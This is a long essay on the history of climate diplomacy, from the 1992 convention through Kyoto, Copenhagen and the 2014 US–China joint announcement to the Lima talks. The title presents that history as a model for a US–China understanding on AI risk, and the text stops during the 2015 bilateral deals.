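# The 2014 US–China climate announcement and the case for a bilateral AI deal that opens the way to wider agreement

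## Why global climate talks were stuck before 2013

On 12 November 2014, in Beijing, US President Barack Obama and Chinese President Xi Jinping together announced national targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Thirteen months later, nearly every state adopted the Paris Agreement, the treaty under which states set their own climate targets and report on them. How far the announcement led to the agreement is disputed. The answer bears on whether a US–China understanding about the risks of artificial intelligence could bring other governments along in the same way.

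The 2014 announcement was important because of the deadlock before it. Since the 1990s, governments had agreed that climate change was a common problem but disagreed about who had to act on it, with the United States and China on opposite sides.

### The 1992 convention and its two groups of states

The talks took place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that governments adopted in May 1992 and that took effect in March 1994. Its objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. It also sets out principles and establishes institutions, and its member states (the "parties") negotiate more specific agreements under it. The parties meet each year at the Conference of the Parties (COP).

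In the preamble of the convention (United Nations, 1992), the parties noted that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still fairly low, and that those countries' share would grow as they met their social and development needs. From this they drew the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Every state has some duty to act because all states share the atmosphere, but the duty is heavier for states that have emitted more and can afford more. The parties agreed that developed countries "should take the lead".

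The convention applied this principle by dividing states into two groups. The developed countries, known as Annex I parties, were the members of the OECD, a club of rich market economies, together with the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. All other countries counted as developing, including China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea as well as the poorest countries. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carried out their commitments would depend on whether developed countries delivered money and technology, and would take into account that growth and ending poverty were the developing countries' "first and overriding priorities".

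Countries could ask to move from one group to the other, but they had little reason to. Malta asked because it had joined the European Union and taken on similar duties there, and the parties added it to the annex in 2009. According to the podcast episode Climate of Trust, China had overtaken the United States as the largest annual emitter by 2006, but it remained in the developing group.

### Kyoto and the Senate

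In 1995, at a meeting in Berlin, the parties agreed to negotiate firmer limits for the Annex I states and to exempt developing countries from new commitments in that round. The negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. It set individual emissions targets for developed states, averaging 5.2% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, but none for developing states.

The United States Senate had rejected this design five months before the negotiators finished it. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), known as the Byrd–Hagel resolution after senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, the Senate opposed signing any agreement that mandated new limits for Annex I states unless it also mandated "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S.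 Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution had no legal force, but a president needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so the vote suggested that an agreement without such commitments was unlikely to be ratified.

The senators thought an agreement that left out developing countries could not solve the problem, because they expected those countries' emissions to pass those of the United States and the other OECD countries as early as 2015. They also feared that American firms would lose jobs and trade to competitors with no emissions limits. Developing countries argued that rich states had caused the warming so far and had grown wealthy in the process without any limits, so it was unfair to impose limits on countries still trying to do the same.

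Both arguments start from true premises, which helps explain why neither side could persuade the other. They also led to incompatible demands about timing. Beijing could point to a treaty, ratified by the United States, in which rich countries had agreed to go first, while the US Senate wanted all countries to be bound in the same period.

President Bill Clinton tried to find a middle position between the two. In October 1997 he pledged that the United States would not accept binding obligations at Kyoto "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort", as quoted in a later resolution before the Wisconsin Legislature. His administration signed the protocol in 1998 anyway, but declined to send it to the Senate until developing countries made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. They made none, and in 2001 President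 George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol. Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States and with no limit on China's emissions.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the protocol violated Byrd–Hagel. That explanation is probably correct but incomplete. The Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, and the resolution had a second condition, about economic harm. A Chinese commitment would have removed the best argument against ratification, but the opposition might well have continued.

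### Copenhagen, 2009

The next round of talks had two tracks, because China and the United States, the world's two largest emitters, had no obligations under Kyoto, and the United States had left it. In one track, the Kyoto parties discussed further cuts by developed states after 2012. In the other, which opened at Bali in 2007, all parties to the convention discussed everything else, including what the United States and the large developing countries would do. Both tracks were due to finish at Copenhagen in December 2009.

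*The Path to Paris* (2021), China-US Focus' account of the two countries' climate diplomacy, describes how Beijing held to two-track talks on the Kyoto model, while Washington wanted a single agreement with binding targets for developing countries too. This dispute affected the preparations, according to the *Summary of the Copenhagen Climate Change Conference* (2009) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks. On the Kyoto track, developed countries resisted discussing numbers unless the United States and the major developing countries were present. On the other track, the draft grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed words.

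About 115 heads of state and government arrived to finish a text that their officials had not gotten ready for them. A leaked Danish draft had already angered developing countries, and on the second Monday their negotiators temporarily stopped work in protest. On the final day, according to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, by the American climate policy think tank C2ES, Obama and a handful of leaders from developing countries settled the basic terms of a short document, the Copenhagen Accord. Obama announced it to the press and flew home. Many delegates first learned of the accord on the internet.

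The closing session began at three in the morning. The Danish prime minister, who was chairing, gave delegates an hour to read the Accord and decide. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, some to its substance and most also to the way a small group had produced it. These few countries could block its adoption because the parties had never agreed on a voting rule and so took decisions by consensus. Papua New Guinea had proposed a two-thirds majority at the start of the conference, but that proposal did not win consensus. After more than seven hours, the conference adopted a decision that only "takes note" of the Accord, which left governments to sign up one by one.

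According to the Bulletin, all the developed countries and most of the developing ones urged adoption of the great-power deal, as did the groups that represent African states, small islands and the least developed countries. The American delegate counted "five or six parties" against. The episode shows that an agreement among powerful countries can fail on procedure if it reaches everyone else on the last night, even when most governments would accept it.

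The Accord was also weak. It set no legally binding cuts for developed countries and no date for world emissions to peak, and delegates called its terms for rich countries a step backwards from Kyoto. Much of the blame fell on China. *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015), a post on the American environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes a widely read article that accused China of having "wrecked" the deal, and a Chinese negotiator who suggested that the American envoy, Todd Stern, was "ignorant". China's only official side event at the conference presented a scholarly argument that, based on historical emissions, China still had "carbon space" to use while the United States and the European Union had already used up theirs.

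### What survived: pledge and review

The useful part of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) was the two empty tables at the end. Developed states were to fill in the first with an economy-wide emissions target for 2020 and its base year, and developing states were to fill in the second with "actions" of their own choosing. Governments had until 31 January 2010 to do this.

The two largest entries had been announced shortly before the conference. The United States had pledged to cut emissions by 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, and a day later China's premier, Wen Jiabao, had promised to cut carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 40 to 45% over the same period. Unlike the American cap on total emissions, China's target allowed emissions to keep rising as long as the economy grew faster. For example, a country whose output triples while its carbon intensity falls by 40% emits 80% more. China had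 long preferred targets of this kind because they did not limit economic growth. Still, Climate of Trust counts the Accord as the first time the two countries took part in a common framework for reducing emissions.

Diplomats call this arrangement pledge and review. Each state chooses its own target, shares it with the others, and reports its progress for them to examine. Under Kyoto, by contrast, negotiators bargained over each developed country's target and wrote the results into a binding treaty. The United States had been the most prominent advocate of pledge and review, because a target that a government sets for itself is not mandated by a treaty and so falls outside the wording of the first Byrd–Hagel condition. The arrangement also suited Beijing, which could offer something without accepting that anyone else had the right to set its target.

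The harder issue was how to review countries' climate actions. China did not want foreign inspectors judging policies it paid for itself, and the United States did not want to rely on Beijing's word. Under a compromise at Copenhagen that reportedly came from those two governments, developing countries would check their own actions at home and report on them every two years. "International consultations and analysis", a term the conference did not define, would follow under rules that respected national sovereignty.

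Pledge and review does not ensure that the pledges are enough in total. A state can promise what it was going to do anyway, and if it misses its target, at most it has to explain why to the others. The advantage is that states can start without first agreeing on who must do what. By 2009, they had been stuck on that question for twelve years.

### Durban and Warsaw

The Accord kept the two tables, and therefore the two groups of states. That division began to weaken in December 2011 at the Durban conference in South Africa, which ran nearly 30 hours over time and ended in a huddle on the floor of the hall at three in the morning. The parties agreed to negotiate, by 2015, a new agreement for the years after 2020. It would be "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", wording loose enough for everyone to accept, and it would be "applicable to all Parties".

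The Durban decision did not mention common but differentiated responsibilities (C2ES, 2011). Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with developing countries, cited diplomatic sources who described the United States as "especially adamant" that the text contain no reference to the convention's principles, which include this one (*Durban Update No. 25*, 2011).

*China Jumps The Firewall*, by the environmental group Sierra Club, called Durban a key first step that left plenty of room for interpretation. That was more accurate than C2ES's conclusion that the parties had effectively discarded the stark division of the Kyoto years, which overstated the change. An agreement can apply to all parties and still require very different things of them. The new talks were still to take place under the convention, including its principles, and two years later the parties wrote into their next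 major decision that the work "shall be guided by the principles of the Convention".

The next decision came at Warsaw in November 2013. The parties invited all states, without regard to group, to "initiate or intensify domestic preparations" for intended nationally determined contributions, and to submit them well before the 2015 conference in Paris. Third World Network's *Lima Update No. 27* (2014) quotes the invitation's condition that the preparations were "without prejudice to the legal nature of the contributions". A government could therefore start work on a number without conceding that the number would bind it. The word "contribution" also helped because it could cover both the "targets" that rich states had at Copenhagen and the "actions" that poor ones had.

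The Warsaw conference thus kept pledge and review in the negotiations for the new treaty, this time with the same invitation to every country. It did not settle what a fair contribution was. Many governments wanted an international process to assess whether the offers were fair and whether together they would hold warming below two degrees. A group of developing countries would accept such an assessment only for the Annex I states, which continued the old dispute over treating the two groups of countries differently.

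### Two countries, 45% of emissions

By the end of 2013, the talks had a deadline and a procedure, but there was no sign of what the largest emitters would offer. At the time of the 2015 Paris conference, Legal Planet put China's share of world emissions at nearly 30% and the American share at about 16%. Together they accounted for about 45%, compared with 11% for the European Union and 6% for India. No agreement could do much without China and the United States, and smaller countries could reasonably wait to see what those two did before making much effort themselves.

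The United States and China each had reasons to wait. If the United States had cut its emissions by a quarter on its own, world emissions would have fallen by about 4%, Americans would have borne the whole cost, and the senators could still have complained that competitors had no limits. Obama also had little political room at home, because the Senate had failed to pass his party's main climate bill and the Republicans had won the House of Representatives in 2010. China still depended on coal and heavy industry for its growth. If it had offered a ceiling on its emissions first, it would have given up the position it had defended since 1992, that rich countries must lead, and weakened its standing with the other developing countries that negotiated beside it. As the Sierra Club observed, the division of countries into two groups gave opponents of climate action in both the United States and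 China the same excuse, that "we" should do nothing until "they" do.

Both positions allowed the two countries to act at the same time. The Senate had asked for commitments in the same period. Beijing's demand that rich countries lead could be met by setting different targets, since the parties had already accepted at Copenhagen that developing countries' emissions would peak later. If each country chose its own target, with an earlier cut for the United States and a later peak for China, the result would partly satisfy both. The joint announcement of November 2014 took this form.

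## 2013–2014: how the joint announcement was made and what it promised

In January 2014, a member of Todd Stern's staff suggested that the United States and China announce their climate targets side by side. Stern was the US State Department's special envoy for climate change from 2009 to 2016. Much of the detail about the negotiation comes from him and John Podesta, the White House counsellor who oversaw Obama's climate policy, and their accounts agree on the main steps. In an interview a few weeks after the announcement, Stern's Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, disagreed with them about whether the two sides had negotiated their targets at all.

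### Groundwork in 2013

Xie was vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that drafts China's five-year plans. He first met Stern in Washington in March 2009. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), a podcast interview, Stern recalled telling him that climate could become a "positive pillar" in a US–China relationship full of quarrels over the South China Sea, human rights and currency. Xie did not agree or disagree at first, Stern said in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*. The Copenhagen conference that December was difficult for both governments, but the two men kept meeting, more than a hundred times by Stern's estimate in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*. They visited each other's home towns, and Stern took Xie to a Chicago Cubs game.

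John Kerry, who became Secretary of State in early 2013, wanted to do more with China on climate. Under him the two governments set up the U.S.–China Climate Change Working Group, which ran joint projects on vehicles, smart grids, carbon capture, energy efficiency, emissions data, forests and industrial boilers. These projects avoided the dispute over which countries had to cut emissions. They were useful partly because the two sides needed something new to report each summer at the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, their annual high-level meeting, and Stern found that the deadline forced decisions.

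In June 2013 Obama and Xi held their first meeting as presidents, at the Sunnylands estate in California, and agreed to work together on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foam. Industry had adopted them to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and people realised only later that HFCs strongly warm the climate. Stern and Xie had negotiated the short text of the agreement in Beijing and then by telephone. They proposed to control HFCs through the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, a route that led to its Kigali Amendment in 2016.

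Using the Montreal Protocol probably made agreement easier. Stern told Georgetown University that developing countries had taken on much the same obligations under the protocol as developed ones, but starting ten years later. China therefore already had duties under it, and did not have to give up the principle it was defending in the climate talks. American officials saw the HFC deal as a sign that China might be open to more, according to The Irrawaddy (2014).

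### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014, Kerry asked Stern what they should do next with China. When Stern took the question to his team, someone suggested that the two countries announce their targets for Paris together in November, when Obama and Xi would both be in Beijing for a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would accept it, because China negotiated as part of the G77, the bloc of developing countries, and might not want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

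In *How a deal was sealed*, the journalist Jeff Goodell (2014) reconstructed what followed, largely from interviews with Podesta and Stern. The Americans thought the Paris conference would probably fail, as Copenhagen had, unless China took part. They also thought China's influence would make India, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico and Indonesia more likely to act if China did.

In February Stern telephoned Xie from Seoul and then joined Kerry in Beijing, where Kerry put the proposal to Xi and other leaders. The Chinese found it interesting, Podesta said, but "were not eager to pursue it". In March Obama sent Xi a letter that dealt with North Korea and the South China Sea and also pressed for a climate agreement covering what each country did after 2020. He raised the agreement again when they met in The Hague at the end of that month, but Xi remained noncommittal.

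The American offer became more credible in June, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the Clean Power Plan, rules to cut emissions from power stations to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. Congress was not going to pass climate legislation, so until then American negotiators had little evidence to show that the United States would keep its promises. A few weeks later, Kerry, Podesta and Stern went to Beijing for the annual dialogue. Podesta and Stern spent a day with their Chinese counterparts trying to work out the cost of various emissions cuts. They also met Zhang Gaoli, the vice-premier responsible for climate, and came away with the message that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. They wanted one sooner, to have more influence over the Paris negotiations. Stern told Goodell at the end of the visit that he did not yet know whether China would offer a cap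 on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

In the first week of September Obama sent a second letter, two pages long, about what the two presidents could achieve in November. Susan Rice, his national security adviser, travelled to China that month and heard that Beijing wanted to go ahead. Xi then did not attend a UN climate summit in New York, and some outsiders took this as a sign that China was not preparing a serious commitment. Zhang went in his place, asked to see Obama, and told him that Xi had decided to make the deal and wanted to announce it around the time of the APEC summit.

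The Chinese did not give numbers until the last week of October, when Podesta and Stern returned to Beijing. China said it would offer to stop the growth of its carbon emissions by 2030. The Americans asked for an earlier year. According to Podesta, the Chinese replied that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030.

With the date fixed, the two sides bargained over the accompanying terms. The Americans feared that a 2030 peak on its own would look like permission to pollute for sixteen more years. They had learned of China's internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and they asked Beijing to publish it. The Chinese hesitated. They also wanted wording about the different obligations of developed and developing countries that the Americans could not accept, and Podesta and Stern flew home without a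 deal.

Officials settled the rest by email and telephone, and accounts differ on how close the talks came to failing. According to Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014), the two sides were still negotiating the targets as Obama's plane was being readied, and it was unclear until shortly before take-off whether they would announce them jointly. Officials quoted in The Irrawaddy described the deal as largely final before he landed. Goodell places the last bargaining on the day before the summit. China agreed to publish the 20% goal, to try to reach its peak before 2030, and to describe the targets as part of a longer move away from carbon. The United States accepted a sentence that kept the distinction between developed and developing countries. Obama and Xi discussed the agreement at a long dinner on 11 November and announced it the next day.

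Many people knew of the talks, but nobody leaked them. Because of this secrecy, neither president would have had to explain a public collapse if the talks had failed, and Podesta said that the Americans could still have walked away in the final week. Other governments learned of the result from the news, as many delegates had learned of the Copenhagen Accord. But the United States and China were announcing their own targets, which no one else needed to adopt, so no third country could block the deal as a handful had blocked the Accord.

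*Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* summarises a December 2014 interview in which Xie told the Chinese magazine Caixin that each country had devised its target independently and that the targets were not subject to negotiation. Podesta's account supports this for the 2030 date, which the Americans tried and failed to move. Kelly Sims Gallagher, a member of the American team, recalled in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *US-China Climate Action After Paris Agreement* that negotiators often returned to the principle that each country should determine its own commitment.

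But Xie's description leaves out the negotiation. Stern said each side had to be comfortable with the other's target before the presidents could announce them together, and the Chinese published their energy goal because the Americans pressed them to. The two governments chose their own numbers, then negotiated which to publish, when, and in what words.

### What the two presidents announced

The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) sets out both countries' pledges in the third of its eight numbered paragraphs. The United States "intends to achieve" a 26 to 28% cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2025 and "to make best efforts" to reach 28%. China likewise intends its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and to make best efforts to peak earlier. It also intends to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy consumption (all energy use, not just electricity)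 to around 20% by 2030. Both countries intend to increase their ambition over time.

The American pledge sets a level for net emissions of all greenhouse gases across the economy in a particular year, while the Chinese pledge covers only carbon dioxide and sets a date for emissions to peak without saying how high the peak can be. If China's emissions grew by 1% a year from 2014 until they peaked in 2030, the peak would be 17% above the 2014 level. At 3% a year it would be 60% above, and China would still meet the pledge. The non-fossil goal narrows the range somewhat, since a fifth of the country's energy would come from sources that emit little or no carbon, but the other four-fifths could still grow with the economy.

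Obama had already promised to cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. If 2005 emissions are set at 100, that promise would bring them to 83 in 2020, and the new target would bring them to between 72 and 74 in 2025. Emissions would fall by about 1.2% a year, compounded, from 2005 to 2020, and then by 2.3% to 2.8% a year until 2025. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014) gives the same rates and describes the new goal as doubling the pace of reduction.

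The calculation assumes that the United States would meet its 2020 goal. If emissions were only 12% below the 2005 level in 2020, the country would have to cut them by 3.4 to 3.9% a year to reach the 2025 target. Stern defended the top of the range as a point on a straight line to an 80% cut by 2050, the administration's long-term goal. Measured against 2005 levels, a straight line from a 17% cut in 2020 to an 80% cut in 2050 passes through 27.5% in 2025. A 28% cut would therefore put the country on the line, and 26% would leave it slightly behind.

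Obama and Xi also repeated the Durban formula, promising to work in the Paris negotiations for an agreement with legal force that would apply to all parties. They said it should reflect "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances". The last six words were an addition to the 1992 principle. They tie a country's duties to circumstances, which can change, and the presidents did not mention the convention's two fixed groups of states. China kept its principle, and the United States could read it as something other than a permanent exemption.

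The presidents hoped that announcing early would "inject momentum into the global climate negotiations" and prompt other countries to come forward with their own actions, preferably by the first quarter of 2015. They also resolved to work together over the following year on the main obstacles to an agreement, a promise that Stern later counted among the important parts of the text.

Much of the rest of the announcement concerns practical cooperation. The two governments extended a joint clean energy research centre for five years and agreed to hold a summit of cities. They also planned a carbon storage project in China, which would inject about a million tons of carbon dioxide underground and bring up about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water a year.

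### Two separate pledges without legal force

The announcement was a political statement that created no legal obligation. It used "intends" where a treaty would use "shall", and it set no penalty for missing targets and no procedure for checking whether targets were met. Obama did not need Congress's approval to make it. The White House said it would file the American target with the UNFCCC as an intended nationally determined contribution, the form of pledge that governments at Warsaw had invited one another to make.

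Neither pledge was conditional on the other, so if either country had abandoned its target, the other's would have stood unchanged. At the press conference in Beijing, recorded in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2014), Obama spoke of "a historic agreement", while Xi said that the two sides had "jointly announced our respective post-2020 targets". Xi's phrase describes the document more accurately. The exchange took place before the announcement, when each country made its willingness to appear with the other depend on what the other would pledge. Afterward, neither had that leverage, and the only pressure left was the embarrassment of failing in public.

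The two countries probably could not have reached a deal without keeping their pledges separate, even though the separation looks like a weakness. If each country's cuts had depended on the other's, each would have needed a way to verify the other's performance, and the two governments had struggled over verification at Copenhagen. A binding exchange might also have needed the Senate's consent.

The pledges had different standing at home. Xie said China would write its commitments into its next two five-year plans, which would make them binding in domestic law. Obama's target rested on existing statutes and regulations his agencies were writing. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Republican leader of the Senate, had already promised to attack the power-plant rules, and a later president could withdraw them. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell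 that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

### What each government gained at home

Xie argued in the Caixin interview that pressure at home counted for more than pressure from abroad. He said that China's economy relied too heavily on natural resources and expansion, and that climate targets would help push through reforms the leadership wanted anyway. Heavy smog in the big cities had also made the public more aware of the environment, which he said had led the government to raise its numerical commitments and speed up reform.

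Goodell cites a study that linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Max Baucus, the American ambassador, thought China's leaders faced "a social revolt" if they did not deal with the pollution. American negotiators tried to persuade the Chinese that cutting carbon would clean the air and make the government more secure.

The argument was partly right, because much of the smog came from burning coal, which is also the main source of China's carbon dioxide. But a power station can filter out most of its soot and sulphur and still emit as much carbon dioxide as before. Concern about smog gave Beijing a strong reason to burn less coal near its cities, but a weaker reason to name a year in which national carbon emissions would peak.

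China also gained in status and on principle. Xi had been promoting what he called a new model of relations between major countries, and the announcement presented him as the American president's equal in setting terms for a global problem. Experts at a Chinese government climate centre valued the sentence on common but differentiated responsibilities more than the targets. They considered American acceptance of the principle a huge gain, and thought the direction of cooperation mattered more than "data and precise dates". American negotiators had pressed for numbers and for as little as possible on the division between rich and poor countries.

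Obama's party had lost control of the Senate a week earlier. The deal let him show that he could still achieve something abroad without Congress, on an issue he saw as part of his legacy. It also weakened a familiar argument against his policies at home. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, said opponents had always claimed there was no point in cutting American emissions while China did nothing. The Senate had formally made a version of this argument in the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997. China's pledge could not meet the resolution's terms, because it was not binding and followed a different schedule, but it did address the complaint behind them.

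In Beijing, Obama spoke about climate at length near the start of his remarks, while Xi gave it two sentences, after investment, trade and military ties. American newspapers treated the announcement as a sensation. Chinese newspapers gave it less space, and Beijing News, which National Law Review's *The Road to Paris 2015* describes as more liberal, did not cover the substance until page 8.

### The dispute over China's pledge

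Opponents in the United States attacked the deal at once. McConnell called it an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014), and John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, objected that Obama's policies were already causing job losses. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it "the most one-sided deal since Manhattan sold for $24 in 1626". He complained, as did many conservatives, that the United States had promised costly cuts over the next decade while China had promised to do nothing until 2030.

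Contrary to the critics' reading, the Chinese pledge required action well before 2030, mainly because of its energy goal. The White House calculated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of additional nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than all its existing coal-fired power stations and close to the entire generating capacity of the United States. Over sixteen years, that meant 50 to 60 gigawatts a year, or roughly one gigawatt every week. Whitehouse said the critics must believe that Chinese leaders would "suddenly build 1,000 gigawatts of clean energy in one night" at the end of 2029. The emissions peak also required early action, because power stations and steelworks run for decades and those built in the 2020s would largely determine emissions in 2030.

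Krauthammer's comparison also depends on counting from each country's current total. China emitted nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as the United States but had more than four times as many people, so its emissions per person were less than half as high. The fairness of a later peak for China depends on whether one compares countries or people, and governments had been arguing about that since 1992.

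Other sceptics argued that China had promised only what would have happened anyway. Some said that it had merely restated targets Beijing had already made public, though China had never before agreed to a peak in its emissions. But the evidence that the pledge required little beyond existing plans is fairly strong. Xie said that several Chinese think-tanks had estimated that emissions would peak between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 at worst if the government took no special measures. The central government combined these studies and chose 2030, the middle of the main range. The 20% energy goal was already an internal target before the Americans asked about it. Even the White House expected China to peak before 2030, because of economic reforms and air-pollution plans already under way.

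The pledge brings the peak forward by a decade compared with the 2040 case, but it may change nothing compared with the policies China already intended to pursue. The main estimates of when the peak would come under those policies ranged from 2025 to 2035, so nobody in 2014 could be sure what would have happened anyway. China could keep its promise without extra effort if the 2025 estimate was right, but would have to do considerably more than planned if the peak was otherwise due in 2035. Some Chinese experts thought the commitments too hard to meet. Xie thought them "attainable with sufficient effort" and noted that the word "around" before 2030 left the government some room if growth, urbanisation and household demand pushed the date back.

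The pledge therefore probably did little by itself to change China's emissions. It more likely made existing plans harder to drop, since the leadership had now announced them to the world beside an American president. Orville Schell, a long-standing American writer on China, thought this mattered a lot in a system where leaders care about keeping face. The same criticism applies, less strongly, to the American pledge. The administration had proposed its power-plant rules five months before the announcement and described the target as achievable under existing law. But Stern recalled a debate over whether to go somewhat beyond what the technical work showed to be feasible, and he considered the final range "quite a stretchy target".

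Environmental campaigners objected instead that both targets were too weak. John Sauven of Greenpeace told Fortune that they fell short of what scientists thought necessary (*U.S., China put on rare show of unity over carbon emissions*, 2014). The International Energy Agency still expected world emissions to grow through 2040, as increases in India and other emerging economies offset reductions in the United States, China and Europe. According to Goodell, negotiators on both sides accepted that the targets would not hold warming to two degrees, but thought the deal worth making because it would change the politics of the Paris talks.

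Supporters made the same argument. In *Bob Perciasepe's statement on US-China climate announcement* (2014), Perciasepe, the president of C2ES, granted that the targets might disappoint many people but expected them to "help get other countries on board". Jairam Ramesh, a former Indian climate negotiator, said that Obama and Xi had ended a deadlock and set a higher standard for other nations. James Fallows, an American journalist who had written widely on China, was more cautious. Physics Today's *Critics denounce China climate pact as "lopsided," "suicidal," and a "charade"* (2014) quotes the summary of his article, which described the global negotiations as not certain to succeed but "no longer guaranteed to fail". A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2014) listed India, Canada, Japan and Australia as the countries that would now come under pressure to make their own offers.

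## 2014–2016: from the joint announcement to a Paris Agreement in force

The annual UN climate conference opened in Lima on 1 December 2014, less than three weeks after Obama and Xi spoke in Beijing. Delegates had to agree on how governments would file their targets in 2015 and to prepare a draft of the new treaty. Both tasks reopened the question of whether rich and poor countries would work under the same rules. American and Chinese negotiators had already found wording for this, adding "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

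### Six words at Lima

Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead lawyer on climate change, wrote the phrase, according to Darby in *Susan Biniaz talks to RTCC about six words*. The wording was therefore American, and it was attached to a principle that the United States had worked to keep out of the Durban decision three years earlier.

In the last days at Lima, many developing countries rejected the draft decision proposed by the officials chairing the talks, as Raman and Bose (2014) reported for Third World Network in *‘Common but differentiated responsibilities’ principle restored in COP 20 decision*. Speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a negotiating group that included China, Malaysia's delegate complained that the draft undermined equity and the principle of differentiated responsibilities. The delegate insisted that the parties respect the convention's division into Annex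 I states and the rest. According to Devex's *COP20 final text not good enough for Paris 2015*, developing countries also feared that changing the two groups would mean rewriting the whole convention and would invite worse amendments.

Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, the Peruvian environment minister who presided over the Lima conference, consulted the groups and published a new text just before midnight on the Saturday. Delegations discussed it for an hour without objecting, and he then gavelled it through in thirty seconds, according to tralac's *UN climate meet clinches decision, Paris deal up for negotiation*. In its third paragraph, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2014), the parties committed themselves to an ambitious agreement that would reflect the 1992 principle "in light of different national circumstances". They had copied the sentence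 from the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change*, apart from the order of a word or two.

Each side described the result as a success for its own view. Malaysia's delegate told the closing session that the principle "has been restored". At the final press conference, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would preside at Paris, called the new wording "dramatic, new and very useful", according to RTCC, a climate news site.

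Both readings fit the text, which restored the 1992 principle but did not mention the annexes that Malaysia had asked the parties to respect. The difference is clearest for China. Stern (2018) notes in *The Paris Agreement and Its Future* that China's emissions were about a third of America's in 1992 and about twice America's by the time he wrote. If circumstances decide a country's duties, China's had grown a great deal by 2018 without anyone needing to move it from one list to the other, whereas if the annexes decide them, China's duties were the same as in 1992.

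The phrase left open who would judge a country's circumstances. Under pledge and review, each government judged its own when it chose its target. This probably made the vague wording acceptable to Beijing, since no other government would decide where China stood on a sliding scale of duties.

Beijing's earlier consent must also have helped. The other Like-Minded countries could hardly treat the sentence as an American trap when a leading member of their group had publicly agreed to it a month before. But Darby's account gives the phrase too much credit for putting the talks "back on track". Malaysia's delegate listed other reasons for accepting the decision. National contributions could cover more than emission cuts, and the parties had dropped most of a plan to examine the targets formally before Paris, which would have begun with a dialogue in June 2015. He still regretted that the decision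 did not mention the convention's article on differentiated commitments or give yearly figures for the money that rich countries would provide.

### Filing the targets in 2015

The parties also repeated the Warsaw timetable at Lima, asking governments that were ready to file their targets by the end of March 2015. Each target had to go beyond what the country was already doing. Governments could choose whether to explain their base year, the period and gases they covered, and why they thought their offer was fair. The UN climate secretariat would publish every filing on its website and report by 1 November on the combined effect of those it had received by 1 October.

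The early deadline was an American idea, and Stern explained the reasoning in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015), a public conversation held five days after the conference ended. Governments that chose their own targets might offer very little, but if they filed early, other governments, journalists and research institutes would have months to examine those targets. Stern expected governments to respond to the threat to their reputations. With the formal assessment gone, there was almost no other pressure on them.

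Switzerland filed its target first, on 27 February 2015, followed by the European Union on 6 March and the United States on 31 March. China filed on 30 June and Brazil at the end of September, with Japan filing in between, in July. India filed on 1 October, the deadline for inclusion in the secretariat's report. Stern remembered the total rising from 7 to 10, 15, 25 and 47, and eventually to 186. The order of filing does not by itself show who influenced whom. The European Union, for example, had settled its target in October 2014, before the Beijing announcement.

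To show what the filings had achieved, Stern cited Climate Action Tracker, a research group that estimates how much warming government policies imply. Its estimate fell from 3.6 degrees in October 2014 to 2.7 degrees a year later, still well above the two-degree goal. As Stern described them, the first figure was based on policies already in place, while the second assumed that governments would also keep their new promises, so part of the drop depended on promises they had not yet carried out.

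### The other two-party deals

While the targets came in, Washington and Beijing each negotiated with other large emitters. Obama discussed climate with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in September 2014 and again in January 2015. When Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, visited Washington in the summer of 2015, the two governments issued a joint document that Stern considered quite important. China issued joint climate statements with India and Brazil in May, with the European Union in June and with France in early November. In the statement with France, Xi and President François Hollande backed a review of the world's progress every five years. The parties adopted such a review at Paris as the "global stocktake" of Article 14.

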